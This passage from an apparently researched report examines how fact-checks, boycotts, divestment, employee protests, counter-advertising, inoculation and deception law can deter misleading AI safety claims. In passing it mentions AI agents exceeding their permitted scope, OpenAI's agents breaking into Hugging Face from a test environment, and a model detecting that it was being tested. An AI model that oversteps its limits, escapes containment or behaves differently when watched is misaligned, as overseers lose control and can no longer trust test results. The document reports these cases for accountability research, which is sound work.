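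The politicians who went through this made fewer incorrect statements afterwards, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because politicians chosen after a bad week are likely to do better the next. Mattozzi and colleagues tested for this by treating other politicians who were eligible that week as if Pagella Politica had checked them. Those politicians improved too, but by less than half as much.

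However, instead of replacing their incorrect statements with correct ones, the politicians made fewer statements overall, and more of those they did make were too vague to check. Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that the politicians had merely learned from honest mistakes, because those who had received a bad fact-check in the previous year reacted at least as strongly as the rest.

Both studies suggest that people who fear exposure become more careful, but the effect is probably weaker for AI companies than for these politicians. Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators partly because the press rarely covers them, so a single bad story stands out. A large AI developer is in the news every day. It also has lawyers and publicists who can turn a checkable claim into an uncheckable one before publication. Critics could test OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its permitted scope in 0%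 of cases much more easily than its description of Astra as the world's most "aligned" model.

### Boycotts and protests

Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". Danye Wang, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, studied store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020. Wang found that consumer pressure rarely succeeds and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power, according to Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. When critics of the American food company Goya called for a boycott in 2020, its sales rose because its supporters bought more.

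Boycotts seem to work by threatening a company's reputation. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 that were reported in at least one of five national newspapers. Over the day activists announced a boycott and the day after, the company's shares fell by an average of 0.46% more than expected from how they normally moved with the market. According to an article from the Kellogg School of Management, where King works, they fell by another 0.7% on average for each later day of national coverage.

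For a company worth $10bn, a 0.46% fall in share price is a loss of $46m in market value. That would get a manager's attention, but the results varied so much between companies that the average is a poor guide to any one boycott. A two-day fall also doesn't show that the company lost money in the long run. Investors may have overreacted, and King did not measure whether the price recovered.

Protests had a similar effect on share prices in an earlier period. *The New York Times* reported 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, and the companies' shares fell by an average of 1% more than expected over the 26 trading days around each protest. Leaving out cases where the company had other important news at the time reduces this to 0.4%. The size of the crowd made no clear difference, but each extra paragraph in the newspaper's report was associated with a further fall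 of about 0.1 percentage points. Investors also reacted more strongly to protests about workers or consumers than to those about other subjects. Companies that had received a lot of coverage in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors felt they already knew them, so a protest may be less likely to shock investors in a famous AI developer.

King cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition, an American civil rights group, called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. But these estimates cover only prominent boycotts, and many others must have failed without press coverage.

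Boycotts sponsored by large campaign groups received more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as those started by informal groups, but the share price did not fall more when they were announced. The choice of target also matters, since an earlier study, King (2008), found that companies were more likely to give in when the media paid a lot of attention and when their reputation or sales had already declined.

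Only 9% of the boycotts in King's data were about problems with a product, so the data are indirect evidence about campaigns over safety claims. The most relevant case may be the three-year boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna over the killing of dolphins in fishing nets. The campaign aimed to associate the deaths of dolphins with a company that wanted families to think of it as healthy and caring. The director of the Earth Island Institute, the environmental group behind the boycott, did not claim to expect a serious loss of sales. In 1990 Heinz agreed to stop buying tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins. An AI developer that presents itself as the responsible choice is vulnerable in the same way, because evidence that it misled people about safety contradicts the reason some customers and staff chose it.

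### Selling shares and voting them

Since the early 2010s, students, churches and others have urged universities and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. In theory, this could raise a company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors. If enough investors refused to hold the shares, the price would fall and new projects would become harder to finance.

Selling a company's shares puts limited pressure on it because someone else buys them. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that the effect on a company's cost of capital depends on how much of the market's wealth the participating investors hold, how large the targeted companies are, and how easily other investments can replace them. Using realistic figures, they found the effect too small to alter a company's plans. To change the cost of capital by more than one percentage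 point, the participating investors would need to hold over 80% of all investable wealth. Earlier research on the boycott of apartheid South Africa also found little effect on the share prices of companies that did business there.

Other evidence is more favourable to divestment. Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues found that oil and gas companies raised less new money in countries where more institutions had pledged to divest. However, those countries may also have had stricter climate policies or other conditions that led investors to leave. Banks that stop lending to coal companies seem to have a larger effect, because it is harder for a small coal company to replace a lender than for a shareholder to find a buyer for its shares.

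Divestment may do more to change public debate. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. They found that as the divestment campaign's radical demands spread, once-marginal ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention. This is a real achievement, but it doesn't make oil more expensive to produce. Divestment from AI companies would probably also affect public debate more than the companies' costs, particularly while other investors are eager to buy their shares.

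Shareholders who keep their shares can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. In 2025 a group of Microsoft investors asked the company to report on how well it prevented customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. In May of that year, Microsoft had said its reviews found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August, journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. After investigating, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services in September.

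The proposal failed in December 2025 with a little over a quarter of the votes, after the board advised shareholders to reject it. It would not have bound the company even if it had passed. Microsoft had acted before the vote, after the news reports and months of protest by its own staff, so the vote cannot have caused the change. But a quarter of the votes at a company of that size represents shares worth a great deal of money, and the board could see from the result that concern extended well beyond activists.

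Such votes have less force at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at Meta, because their founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes. Companies whose shares are not publicly traded don't face these proposals.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

In 2018 Google's employees persuaded the company to give up military work that it expected to be profitable. Google had a contract for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

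The head of Google's cloud business told staff that the contract was worth only $9m, but leaked emails showed that Google had expected $15m at first and perhaps $250m a year eventually. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, which included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Google removed the promise from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By then, staff had less power. Google had made large job cuts in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

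*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, published a few months after the Google employees' original victory, cites it as evidence that employees can stop an AI company from doing something profitable. Baum acknowledged that the dispute was not about misinformation. It was about what Google did, and many people hold strong moral views about weapons, so an exaggerated safety claim might not provoke 4,000 people to sign a letter. Employees are still best placed to object to such a claim, because some of them ran the safety tests.

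Google's reversal shows how easily a company can undo a concession that exists only in its own policy. The employees still won several years of restraint, and Google did not get the revenue it had hoped for from Maven. But the Department of Defense continued the project with other contractors, so the protest changed Google's role more than the project itself.

### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

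The campaign over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is more relevant to safety claims, because it concerned what campaigners considered a broken promise to give the public information. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assessed the risks of their most advanced models and what part outsiders, such as governments, played in the testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a safety report, describing the release as experimental. About three weeks later it published a short model card (a document that describes a model and its test results), which experts criticised for its lack of detail. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

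PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, organised a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, where dozens of people held a mock trial of the company. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitment. The campaign asked Google to define "deployment" to include any release to the public, set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and disclose which outside bodies had tested each model and when.

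Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks.

The later release was better, but it is hard to know how much the campaign contributed. Journalists and researchers had also complained, competitors often published such documents at launch, and Google did not call Gemini 3 Pro experimental. The demands were well chosen. The dispute had arisen because "deployment" could mean two things, and an agreed definition would make the next broken promise easier to prove. Unlike a typical boycott, the campaign did not need customers to give anything up, and the parliamentarians could eventually vote on a law.

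### How pressure can backfire

People who want AI to be safe often need the cooperation of the companies they criticise. Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models, and safety researchers want developers to adopt their methods. Baum warns that criticising people who may be building superintelligence could make them less willing to listen to advice on safety. It could also make them more willing, depending on their personality and circumstances.

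The tone of the criticism probably matters. One of Baum's examples is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that as far as he knew there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence, when a survey had identified 45. Baum suggested spreading the message that Pinker, whose latest book was called *Enlightenment Now*, was "unenlightened about AI". Publishing the list of 45 projects would have corrected the mistake just as well, without giving Pinker a reason to defend it. Baum also points out that critics can gain a reputation for negativity, and that professional contrarians may enjoy the attention.

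Campaigners can reduce this risk by dividing the work. One group can protest outside a company's office while another tests its models. The protest may even help the testers by making them look moderate. But this works only if the company can tell the groups apart, which is harder if they share staff or donors.

Companies under pressure also publicise their good works, such as charitable donations or environmental projects. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted companies' press releases about such works before and after 221 boycotts. They compared each company with another of similar size and reputation that was not facing a boycott.

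The boycotted companies went from an average of 2.4 such announcements to 3.4, while the others fell slightly, from 2.6 to 2.4. The increase was larger when newspapers covered the boycott more heavily. The announcements did not have to address the accusation. McDonnell and King argue that their purpose was to dilute the bad publicity, and that a direct denial would have drawn more attention to it. An AI company accused of exaggerating a test result could respond similarly, with a grant for safety research or a new set of principles, which might be worthwhile but would not correct the claim.

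A third danger is that companies stop talking. Baum explains this by comparing greenwashing, which is aimed at people who value environmental protection, with what researchers call brownwashing, where a company keeps quiet about what it does for the environment. It might do so because some of its customers dislike environmental causes, or because investors would worry about the expense.

Baum sees some good in greenwashing. An oil company that advertises the solar panels on its headquarters gives itself too much credit, but it may also correctly tell people that humans are warming the planet. If the public wanted accurate information about superintelligence, AI companies might similarly spread it while exaggerating their own contribution. Baum accepts that this could make companies less accountable. The benefit also seems smaller for claims about a particular product, since a hospital choosing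 an AI system needs to know whether that system is safe, and true statements about AI in general don't establish that.

An AI company could brownwash, or understate its safety work, to please investors who regard that work as a delay. It could also say little about the work for fear of criticism. Some companies have done this with climate targets. In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a climate consultancy, about a quarter of companies with science-based targets for cutting emissions did not plan to publicise them. The Italian politicians who spoke less, and more vaguely, after being fact-checked were responding to a similar incentive.

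AI developers voluntarily publish much of what outsiders know about their models' failures, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and it would be a serious loss if they stopped. If critics treat one company's admission as a scandal and ignore a competitor that published nothing, both companies will learn to publish less.

### Rewarding accurate statements

The deterrence condition compares a misleading claim with an honest alternative worth nothing extra. In practice a company has at least two honest alternatives, silence and candour, and they do not have the same value. If D is what the company gains overall by publishing accurate information, after subtracting the cost of any criticism, its options are worth:

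- misleading the public: B − p(R + L)
- saying nothing: 0
- publishing accurate information: D

In the earlier example, a misleading claim is worth $100m to a company, which loses $500m if someone exposes it. Suppose that candour would earn the company $30m in trust but cost it $50m in bad publicity, so D is −$20m. As before, the company makes the claim when the chance of exposure is 10%, because the claim's expected value is then $50m, and drops it at 30%. But it then says nothing, because silence costs $20m less than candour. Raising the chance of exposure further, even to 100%, will not make the company candid.

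Campaigners who want information therefore have to see that companies are rewarded for disclosing it or penalised for withholding it. Disclosure laws can provide the penalties, and customers, staff and investors can provide the rewards. A large customer could prefer suppliers that publish the tests their models failed, and researchers could ask what a company publishes before accepting a job there. Before reporting that a company has admitted a problem, journalists could compare its disclosures with those of other companies. Rankings that count only public evidence, such as the audit of the White House commitments, already penalise secrecy.

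In this example, once the risk of exposure had made lying unprofitable, a reward of just over $20m would be enough to make candour more profitable than silence. At the original 10% risk, the reward would have to be more than $70m, because candour would also have to be more profitable than the misleading claim. The two approaches work best together, and whether rewards matter as much as penalties depends on which option the company would otherwise choose.

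There is little direct evidence on rewarding honesty. Baum mentions the Pro-Truth Pledge, whose signatories promise not to spread misinformation and to ask others to retract it. Signing gives people a reputation for honesty that they can lose, but the early evidence that it improves their behaviour is mostly anecdotal.

Companies can also abuse rewards for disclosure. A company could confess to trivial faults to look honest, or publish long reports that leave out the worst results. Critics can limit this by giving credit only for information that outsiders can check, and giving more credit for results that hurt the company's sales. They can also praise a company for disclosing a danger and still oppose the product's release.

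## Warning the public: counter-advertising and inoculation

A misleading claim is worth less to a company when fewer people believe it. In the earlier example, the claim was worth $100m and exposure would cost $500m, so the company broke even at a 20% chance of exposure. If a third fewer people believed the claim, and the gain shrank in proportion, the claim would be worth about $67m. The break-even chance would then fall to about 13%, even if the company were no more likely to be caught.

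Campaigners have used counter-advertising to try to make people harder to mislead. These paid messages attack a product or the conduct of the industry that sells it. Psychologists have developed inoculation, which warns people of a misleading claim or technique before they meet it.

### The "truth" campaigns

In 1997 Florida settled its lawsuit against the tobacco industry for $11.3bn. Hicks writes in *The strategy behind Florida's "truth" campaign* that the settlement provided $200m for a two-year programme to discourage young people from using tobacco. Hicks ran the advertising agency that the state hired for the programme.

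Teenagers already knew that smoking kills, but the Communication Initiative, which collects accounts of public campaigns, reports that they still saw it as rebellious. Florida's "truth" campaign therefore encouraged them to rebel against the cigarette companies.

Accounts differ on how openly the campaign attacked the industry at first. According to The Communication Initiative, a clause in the settlement initially prevented direct attacks, so the campaign targeted the industry's supporters in advertising and publishing. Slater writes in *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, an appendix to an Institute of Medicine report, that the campaign attacked the industry first and had to change its message later.

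Within about two years, the share of middle school students who had used tobacco in the past month fell from 18.5% to 11.1%, and the share of high school students from 27.4% to 22.6%. Florida nevertheless cut the programme's budget from $78m to $38.7m in 1999–2000, and then in stages to $1m by 2003.

Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, tracked smoking afterwards through telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds. Smoking kept falling until 2004, when most respondents still remembered the advertisements. Between 2004 and 2006 it rose by 21% among those aged 16 and over, though this increase only just reached statistical significance. The timing suggests that the campaign's effect faded as new teenagers replaced those who had seen it. But the surveys covered only Florida, so they cannot rule out a cause unrelated to the advertisements.

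In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, a charity created by the 1998 national tobacco settlement to reduce smoking among the young, took the "truth" campaign nationwide. In the campaign's best-known advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to show how many people tobacco killed each day. Other advertisements used the industry's own records. In "Shredder", two youths with megaphones offered a tobacco company a giant shredder for its embarrassing reports, including one from 1981 that called today's teenager "tomorrow's potential regular customer".

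### Whether the advertisements reduced smoking

Matthew Farrelly and colleagues published the main evaluation of the national campaign in 2005. They compared places in the United States that saw more of the advertising with places that saw less, because there was no identical country without a campaign to use as a comparison. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that reviews evidence on public programmes, explains their method.

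The researchers used a national survey of about 50,000 school students a year from 1997 to 2002, and matched each school to one of 210 television markets. They measured the advertising in each market in gross rating points, the percentage of the audience reached multiplied by the number of times it saw the advertisements. For example, reaching 60% of teenagers five times each makes 300 points. They then checked whether smoking was less common where the campaign had advertised more.

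It was. Nationally, the share of students who had smoked in the past month fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The researchers estimated that it would have fallen to 19.6% without the campaign. The campaign's share of the decline was therefore:

(19.6 − 18.0) ÷ (25.3 − 18.0) = 22%

That is about 300,000 fewer young smokers, a large benefit for public health. It also means that 78% of the decline would have happened anyway. Cigarettes had become more expensive, and many states were running their own anti-smoking programmes. The researchers adjusted for both, and for local income and education, but places that received more advertising may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Rural areas, for instance, tended to have more smokers and receive less of the advertising. Slater adds that the evaluators had a close relationship with the campaign, but thinks the method probably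 underestimated the campaign's effect, because it ignored differences in how much advertising individuals in the same market saw.

A second study by Farrelly's team followed a group of young people over time and estimated that the campaign had kept about 456,000 youths from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "promising" and advises some caution about both results.

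A randomised test was less encouraging. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that assigned extra "truth" advertising to some communities. People in those communities were only slightly more likely to have noticed the campaign, and there was no significant difference in smoking. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because it included only seven communities, two of which got the extra advertising.

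Davis and colleagues then compared individual students. Among those who did not smoke at the start, the odds of taking up smoking were 25% lower for students who remembered seeing "truth" often than for those who remembered seeing it rarely. This is weaker evidence than a successful experiment would have been, because young people who dislike smoking may pay more attention to advertisements against it.

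The tobacco industry's own campaigns help test that explanation. From 1998 to 2002 Philip Morris ran "Think. Don't Smoke", which showed wholesome teenagers giving their reasons for not smoking and didn't mention the companies' conduct. If non-smokers simply remembered anti-smoking advertisements better, this campaign should have looked effective too. But students who often remembered it had 76% higher odds of developing an intention to smoke soon, though they were no more likely to start. *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded prevention advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) found no general benefit from the companies' advertisements for young people, and possible harm from those aimed at parents.

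The tobacco companies may not have cared whether their campaigns worked. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* cites industry documents showing that the Philip Morris campaign was mainly public relations. The company counted its media mentions but never checked whether fewer young people smoked.

This evidence does not establish that "truth" worked because it attacked the industry. The campaign also had facts about disease, fashionable young actors and a brand that teenagers liked. When researchers in California randomly assigned secondary school students to watch different kinds of anti-smoking advertisement, those about the industry's conduct did not significantly reduce the students' intention to smoke, while true stories about people harmed by smoking reduced it by 35%. The researchers suspected that Californian teenagers had grown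 tired of years of attacks on the industry. Slater cautions that such tests compare particular advertisements, so a well-made example of one approach can beat a poor example of another.

Later results are also mixed. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* used data from 2002 to 2017 and found that seeing the televised campaign in the last year of school made no detectable difference to whether people had started smoking by 19 or 20. By then young people were leaving television for social media, which the study did not cover. In contrast, Truth Initiative's *truth® campaign successful in saving lives and preventing youth smoking* (2017) estimates that the campaign kept more than 300,000 young people from smoking in 2015 and 2016. Truth Initiative, the new name of the foundation that runs the campaign, has an interest in showing that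 it works.

"truth" probably prevented a good deal of smoking in its first years, when it was new and well funded. The effect of a similar campaign on an AI company is harder to predict. A teenager can act on an advertisement by refusing a cigarette, but many people have no say in whether their employer or hospital uses an AI system. A campaign about AI would have to work largely through voters and business customers. Slater notes that researchers had barely studied how anti-smoking campaigns affected public support for regulation.

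### What the settlement allowed campaigners to say

The tobacco companies paid for the national campaign. The 1998 settlement required them to pay $250m for public education in 1999 and $300m a year for the next four years, a total of $1.45bn. They also had to pay $25m a year for nine years to support the foundation.

In return, they obtained limits on what the advertisements could say. The advertisements could cover only the addictiveness, health effects and social costs of tobacco, and could not be a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company.

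Lorillard, one of the companies, sued the foundation in 2002 for breaking that last condition. One of its examples was the advertisement "Hypnosis", in which youths drove through a rich suburb at night, playing a soothing recording to help tobacco executives find new jobs. In a radio advertisement, a dog walker telephoned Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, because both urine and cigarettes contain urea.

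The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. It interpreted "vilification" to mean a denunciation that is both unfounded and either abusive or slanderous. The advertisements were not unfounded, because Lorillard did not dispute the facts in them. They were not abusive or slanderous either, because the young people in them were polite, even helpful, and the dog walker never accused the company of putting dog urine in cigarettes. The clause therefore allowed advertisements that badly embarrassed a company, as long as the facts were right and the tone was friendly.

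The foundation's website had also offered visitors a form letter to email to tobacco employees, with blanks that some visitors filled with obscenities. A lower court considered these emails personal attacks but awarded Lorillard nothing. The company had blocked them for less than $1,000, and the foundation had already removed the feature.

The lawsuit and the loss of funding harmed the campaign more than the clause did. Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reported that the case, which lasted more than four years, could have shut the foundation down, and that both the case and funding cuts had hampered the campaign. By 2009 the campaign's funding had fallen by more than half from its 2001 peak.

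Critics of AI companies have signed no such settlement, so ordinary defamation law is the main limit on what they can say about a company. These critics also have no such income. AI companies and their executives already pay for election advertising, but no court or settlement has made them pay for advertisements about their own conduct.

### Why corrections often come too late

Most of the tobacco companies' claims were decades old by the time the "truth" campaign countered them. A claim that people have believed for years can still influence them after they learn that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, which *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) defines as the effect that information still has on people's reasoning and decisions after it is retracted and corrected.

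People in the earlier experiments may have kept blaming the chemicals for the fire because the correction gave no other cause, so they fell back on the only one they knew. A correction is therefore more likely to work if it includes an explanation. Suppose an AI company withdraws a claim that its model never broke a rule in testing. Customers may accept the correction and still think of the model as the safe one. They would be less likely to do so if they also learned why the original result was wrong, for instance that the model had detected that it was being tested.

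The same problem limits corrective statements, in which a court makes a company publicly correct its earlier claims, but warning people in advance that they may be misled can help. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that such warnings reduce people's later reliance on retracted information (the continued influence effect) without eliminating it, and that a specific warning about this effect works better than a general one.

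Buczel and colleagues tested whether inoculation makes later corrections more effective. Inoculated people relied less on the false information when the correction came from a highly credible source. Without inoculation, the source's credibility made no difference. This suggests that it is worth campaigners' time to prepare the public even when a correction will follow, and to find somebody trusted to deliver it.

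### How inoculation works

Inoculation is named after vaccination, which prepares the body for a disease by exposing it to a weakened form. An inoculation message has two parts. The forewarning tells people that someone may try to mislead them. The refutation then shows them a weakened example of the misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it. Many people call this "prebunking", but that term also covers simple warnings and labels without a refutation.

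In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested messages meant to counter two techniques that the tobacco industry had used. They asked Americans in two experiments what share of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. The true figure is about 97%.

In the experiment on false balance, participants read an invented news article that gave equal treatment to scientists who accept human-caused warming and those who reject it. Beforehand, some read how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to make the science of smoking look unsettled. Others read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and some read both.

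The experiment on fake experts used text from a real petition denying that greenhouse gases were disrupting the climate. More than 31,000 people with science degrees had signed it. That number is about 0.3% of Americans who had earned science degrees since 1970, and over 99% of the signatories had no expertise in climate science. The inoculation, which did not mention the petition, showed an old cigarette advertisement in which 20,679 doctors vouched for Lucky Strikes and explained how companies use people who merely look like experts.

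| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement, false balance (714 people) | Average estimate, fake experts (392 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 54.5% |
| Misleading text | 63.5% | 44.5% |
| Inoculation, then misleading text | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Inoculation alone | Not tested | 50.4% |
| The 97% figure, then misleading text | 86.1% | Not tested |
| The 97% figure and inoculation, then misleading text | 83.9% | Not tested |

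Among people who read the misleading text, inoculation raised estimates by 6.5 percentage points in one experiment and 7.1 in the other. Both effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but enough to cancel most or all of the damage.

Cook and colleagues conclude that inoculation neutralised the misinformation, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests, particularly in the experiment on fake experts. In that experiment, the average harm from the petition and the average protection from the inoculation both fell just short of statistical significance. The clearer result was that the petition mainly misled people who strongly supported free markets, and that inoculation prevented this. That is encouraging for campaigners, who often struggle to reach people whose politics incline them to believe the company.

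The table also shows that telling people the correct figure worked much better than inoculation. It raised their estimates by almost 23 points, and adding the inoculation raised them no further. Where a well-established fact contradicts a company's claim, campaigners should probably start with the fact. There is no such fact on many questions about advanced AI, and a warning about the technique may be the best they can offer.

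### Whether the protection lasts

The people in these experiments had just read the warning and were concentrating. In the experiment on false balance, the researchers excluded 341 of the 1,092 people recruited because they failed attention checks. Someone scrolling on a phone probably pays about as little attention as the people who were excluded.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* tested the method outside the laboratory. The researchers made short videos about five kinds of manipulation, such as false choices and scapegoating, using harmless examples from sources such as the cartoon *Family Guy*. In a trial on YouTube with more than 22,000 users, people who had seen a video as an advertisement were about 5% better at recognising the technique. The gain is modest, but a short advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply.

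People recognise a technique more easily when a researcher asks about it than when they have to notice it unprompted. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the skill carries over to ordinary browsing, and found that inoculation had a limited benefit.

The protection also fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Written and video messages could still work after a month, while the effect of inoculation games seemed to fade faster. Reminders that strengthened people's memory of the lesson helped restore the protection. If a campaign expects a company to make a misleading claim during a debate over a law, it would therefore do better to warn people a few days before the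 debate than a year ahead, and to repeat the warning.

In *False and Misleading Information*, a review for the UK government, Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call prebunking a "first line of defence" with strong evidence behind it, provided people get boosters. They consulted experts including Cook, Lewandowsky and other leading supporters of inoculation, but relied mainly on published research.

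A more serious worry is that warnings about deception may make people distrust everything. Critics of inoculation games argue that players become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. Cook and colleagues found little sign of such general distrust. Trust in climate scientists did not change in either experiment, while trust in the scientists who rejected the consensus fell in the one experiment that measured it. People who read the inoculation about fake experts without any misleading text gave a slightly lower estimate of scientific agreement than people who read nothing (50.4% against 54.5%), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

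Their result is less reassuring for AI. The dissenting scientists in the climate experiments were wrong, so trusting them less did no harm. When experts honestly disagree, a message that lowers trust in one side may mislead people in the other direction. Companies can also inoculate the public against their critics by warning that "alarmists" will soon exaggerate some danger, and sometimes that warning would be fair.

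### A message about calls for more research

The claim that more research is needed before any rule is a good test of whether campaigners can avoid this problem, because cigarette companies used it to stall and honest scientists use it all the time. A short inoculation against the misleading version could read:

> You may soon hear that it is too early for any rule on a new technology because more research is needed. Often more research is needed. But if a carmaker said, "Nobody knows why our brakes fail, so we shouldn't have to report brake failures," not knowing might be a reason to wait before banning the car, but it would also be a reason to start collecting reports. When someone wants more research before any rule, you can ask whether they would support a rule that helps the research happen.

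The opening gives the forewarning. The carmaker's argument is the weakened example. It has the same form but would fool few readers, and the next two sentences refute it. The closing question applies the earlier test for telling real doubt from stalling, a test that someone who opposes only a ban can easily pass.

The message leaves out the tobacco companies, although Cook and colleagues used them in theirs. Mentioning them would make the message more memorable, but it would also encourage readers to think of anyone who asks for research as a liar. The message also ends with a question, because a company may have a good answer, such as that a particular reporting rule would expose security flaws to attackers.

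To find out whether the message works, a researcher would have to test it on honest statements as well as misleading ones. One group could read a company's claim that all rules must wait for better science. Another could read a scientist's request for two years of compulsory incident reports before Parliament sets any limits. Half of each group would see the message first. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

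| Message | Accept the company's claim | Accept the scientist's request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| The message above | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| "People who ask for more research are stalling" | 30% | 32% | 2 points |

A campaigner who measured only belief in the company's claim would choose the crude message in the last row, because it would reduce the company's gain the most. But it would do so by making people almost as suspicious of the scientist as of the company.

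### Tests of messages about AI companies

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether counter-advertising or inoculation changes how people respond to an AI company's safety claims. The closest studies concern other kinds of messages.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) comes closest in method to warning the public about corporate misinformation. People talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their opinions. The researchers randomly chose some of them to see a general warning first, and in one study a further group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. The warning helped people resist persuasion, but it concerned what a chatbot was trying to do in one conversation, not what a company gains when the public thinks its products are safe.

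*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether describing AI systems in human terms changes people's views of them. It included articles about severe risks to society, mainly to check that a single reading session could shift opinion at all. It did not test company motives.

Campaigners have also tested messages in focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August, in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging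 Face, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports that this had a sizable effect on both groups, and that talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as scaremongering.

This fits the argument of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that direct appeals about human extinction may be a poor way to mobilise the public. It also suggests that inside information and independent investigations can give campaigners better material than executives' predictions. But these were focus groups, with no random assignment and no published scores. The second script also differed in other ways, such as adding an argument about AI making people stupid, so the break-in may not account for all of its effect. People can also conclude too much from such a story, because one escape from a test environment is good evidence that a company's controls failed but much weaker evidence that AI will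 cause a catastrophe.

The same participants heard a script in favour of AI, and did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for regulation and calls the arguments in favour of AI weak, so a better-written script might have been more convincing. However, Willison (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the claim that AI will cure cancer has become a cliché and that "most people think it is deceptive".

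If that is right, advertisements warning the public to distrust AI companies' promises would often repeat what people already think. A safety claim can still help a company if a smaller audience believes it, such as hospital managers who buy its products or legislators who decide whether to regulate them. Neither the focus groups nor the experiments tested messages on those people.

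## Court cases over false safety claims: tobacco, oil and social media

Campaigners can persuade people to distrust a company, but it usually takes a court to make the company pay a penalty, open its files or publicly correct what it said. To win, a lawyer has to show that the company's statements meet a legal definition of wrongdoing. American law has several such definitions, and the choice among them has strongly influenced the outcomes of the largest cases.

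### The legal test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a 1983 policy statement, it explained that it considers a practice deceptive if three things are true:

1. A statement or omission is likely to mislead people. The FTC judges the overall impression, so a literally true claim can be deceptive, and the agency does not have to find anyone who believed it.
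2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people decide about the product. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, along with claims about health or safety.

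"Light" cigarettes show how a true statement can be deceptive. They produced less tar than regular cigarettes in laboratory smoking machines, but people took deeper puffs or covered the air holes in the filter with their fingers, and inhaled about as much tar as before. Many smokers thought "light" meant less harmful, and some switched to these brands instead of quitting.

The test does not cover puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In a car advertisement, "the ride of your life" is puffery, whereas a five-star crash rating is a factual claim. Companies often argue that assurances such as "safety is our priority" are also puffery, and they are more likely to win that argument if they promised nothing specific.

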